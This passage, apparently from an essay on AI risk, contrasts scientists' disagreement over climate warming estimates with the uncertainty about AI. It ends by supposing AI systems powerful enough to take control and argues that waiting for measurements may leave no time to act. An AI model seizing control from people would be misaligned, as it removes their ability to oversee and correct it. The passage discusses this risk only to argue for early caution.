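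Climate scientists agree much less about the future. In 2021 the UN's climate panel judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius, a wide range after four decades of work. Climate scientists' estimates of the probability that warming will destroy civilisation would probably vary widely too. Scientists usually reach near-unanimity through measurements that rule out the alternatives. Researchers may one day have such measurements of how AI systems behave when they are powerful enough to take control, but anyone who waits for them is assuming there will still be time to act on the results.
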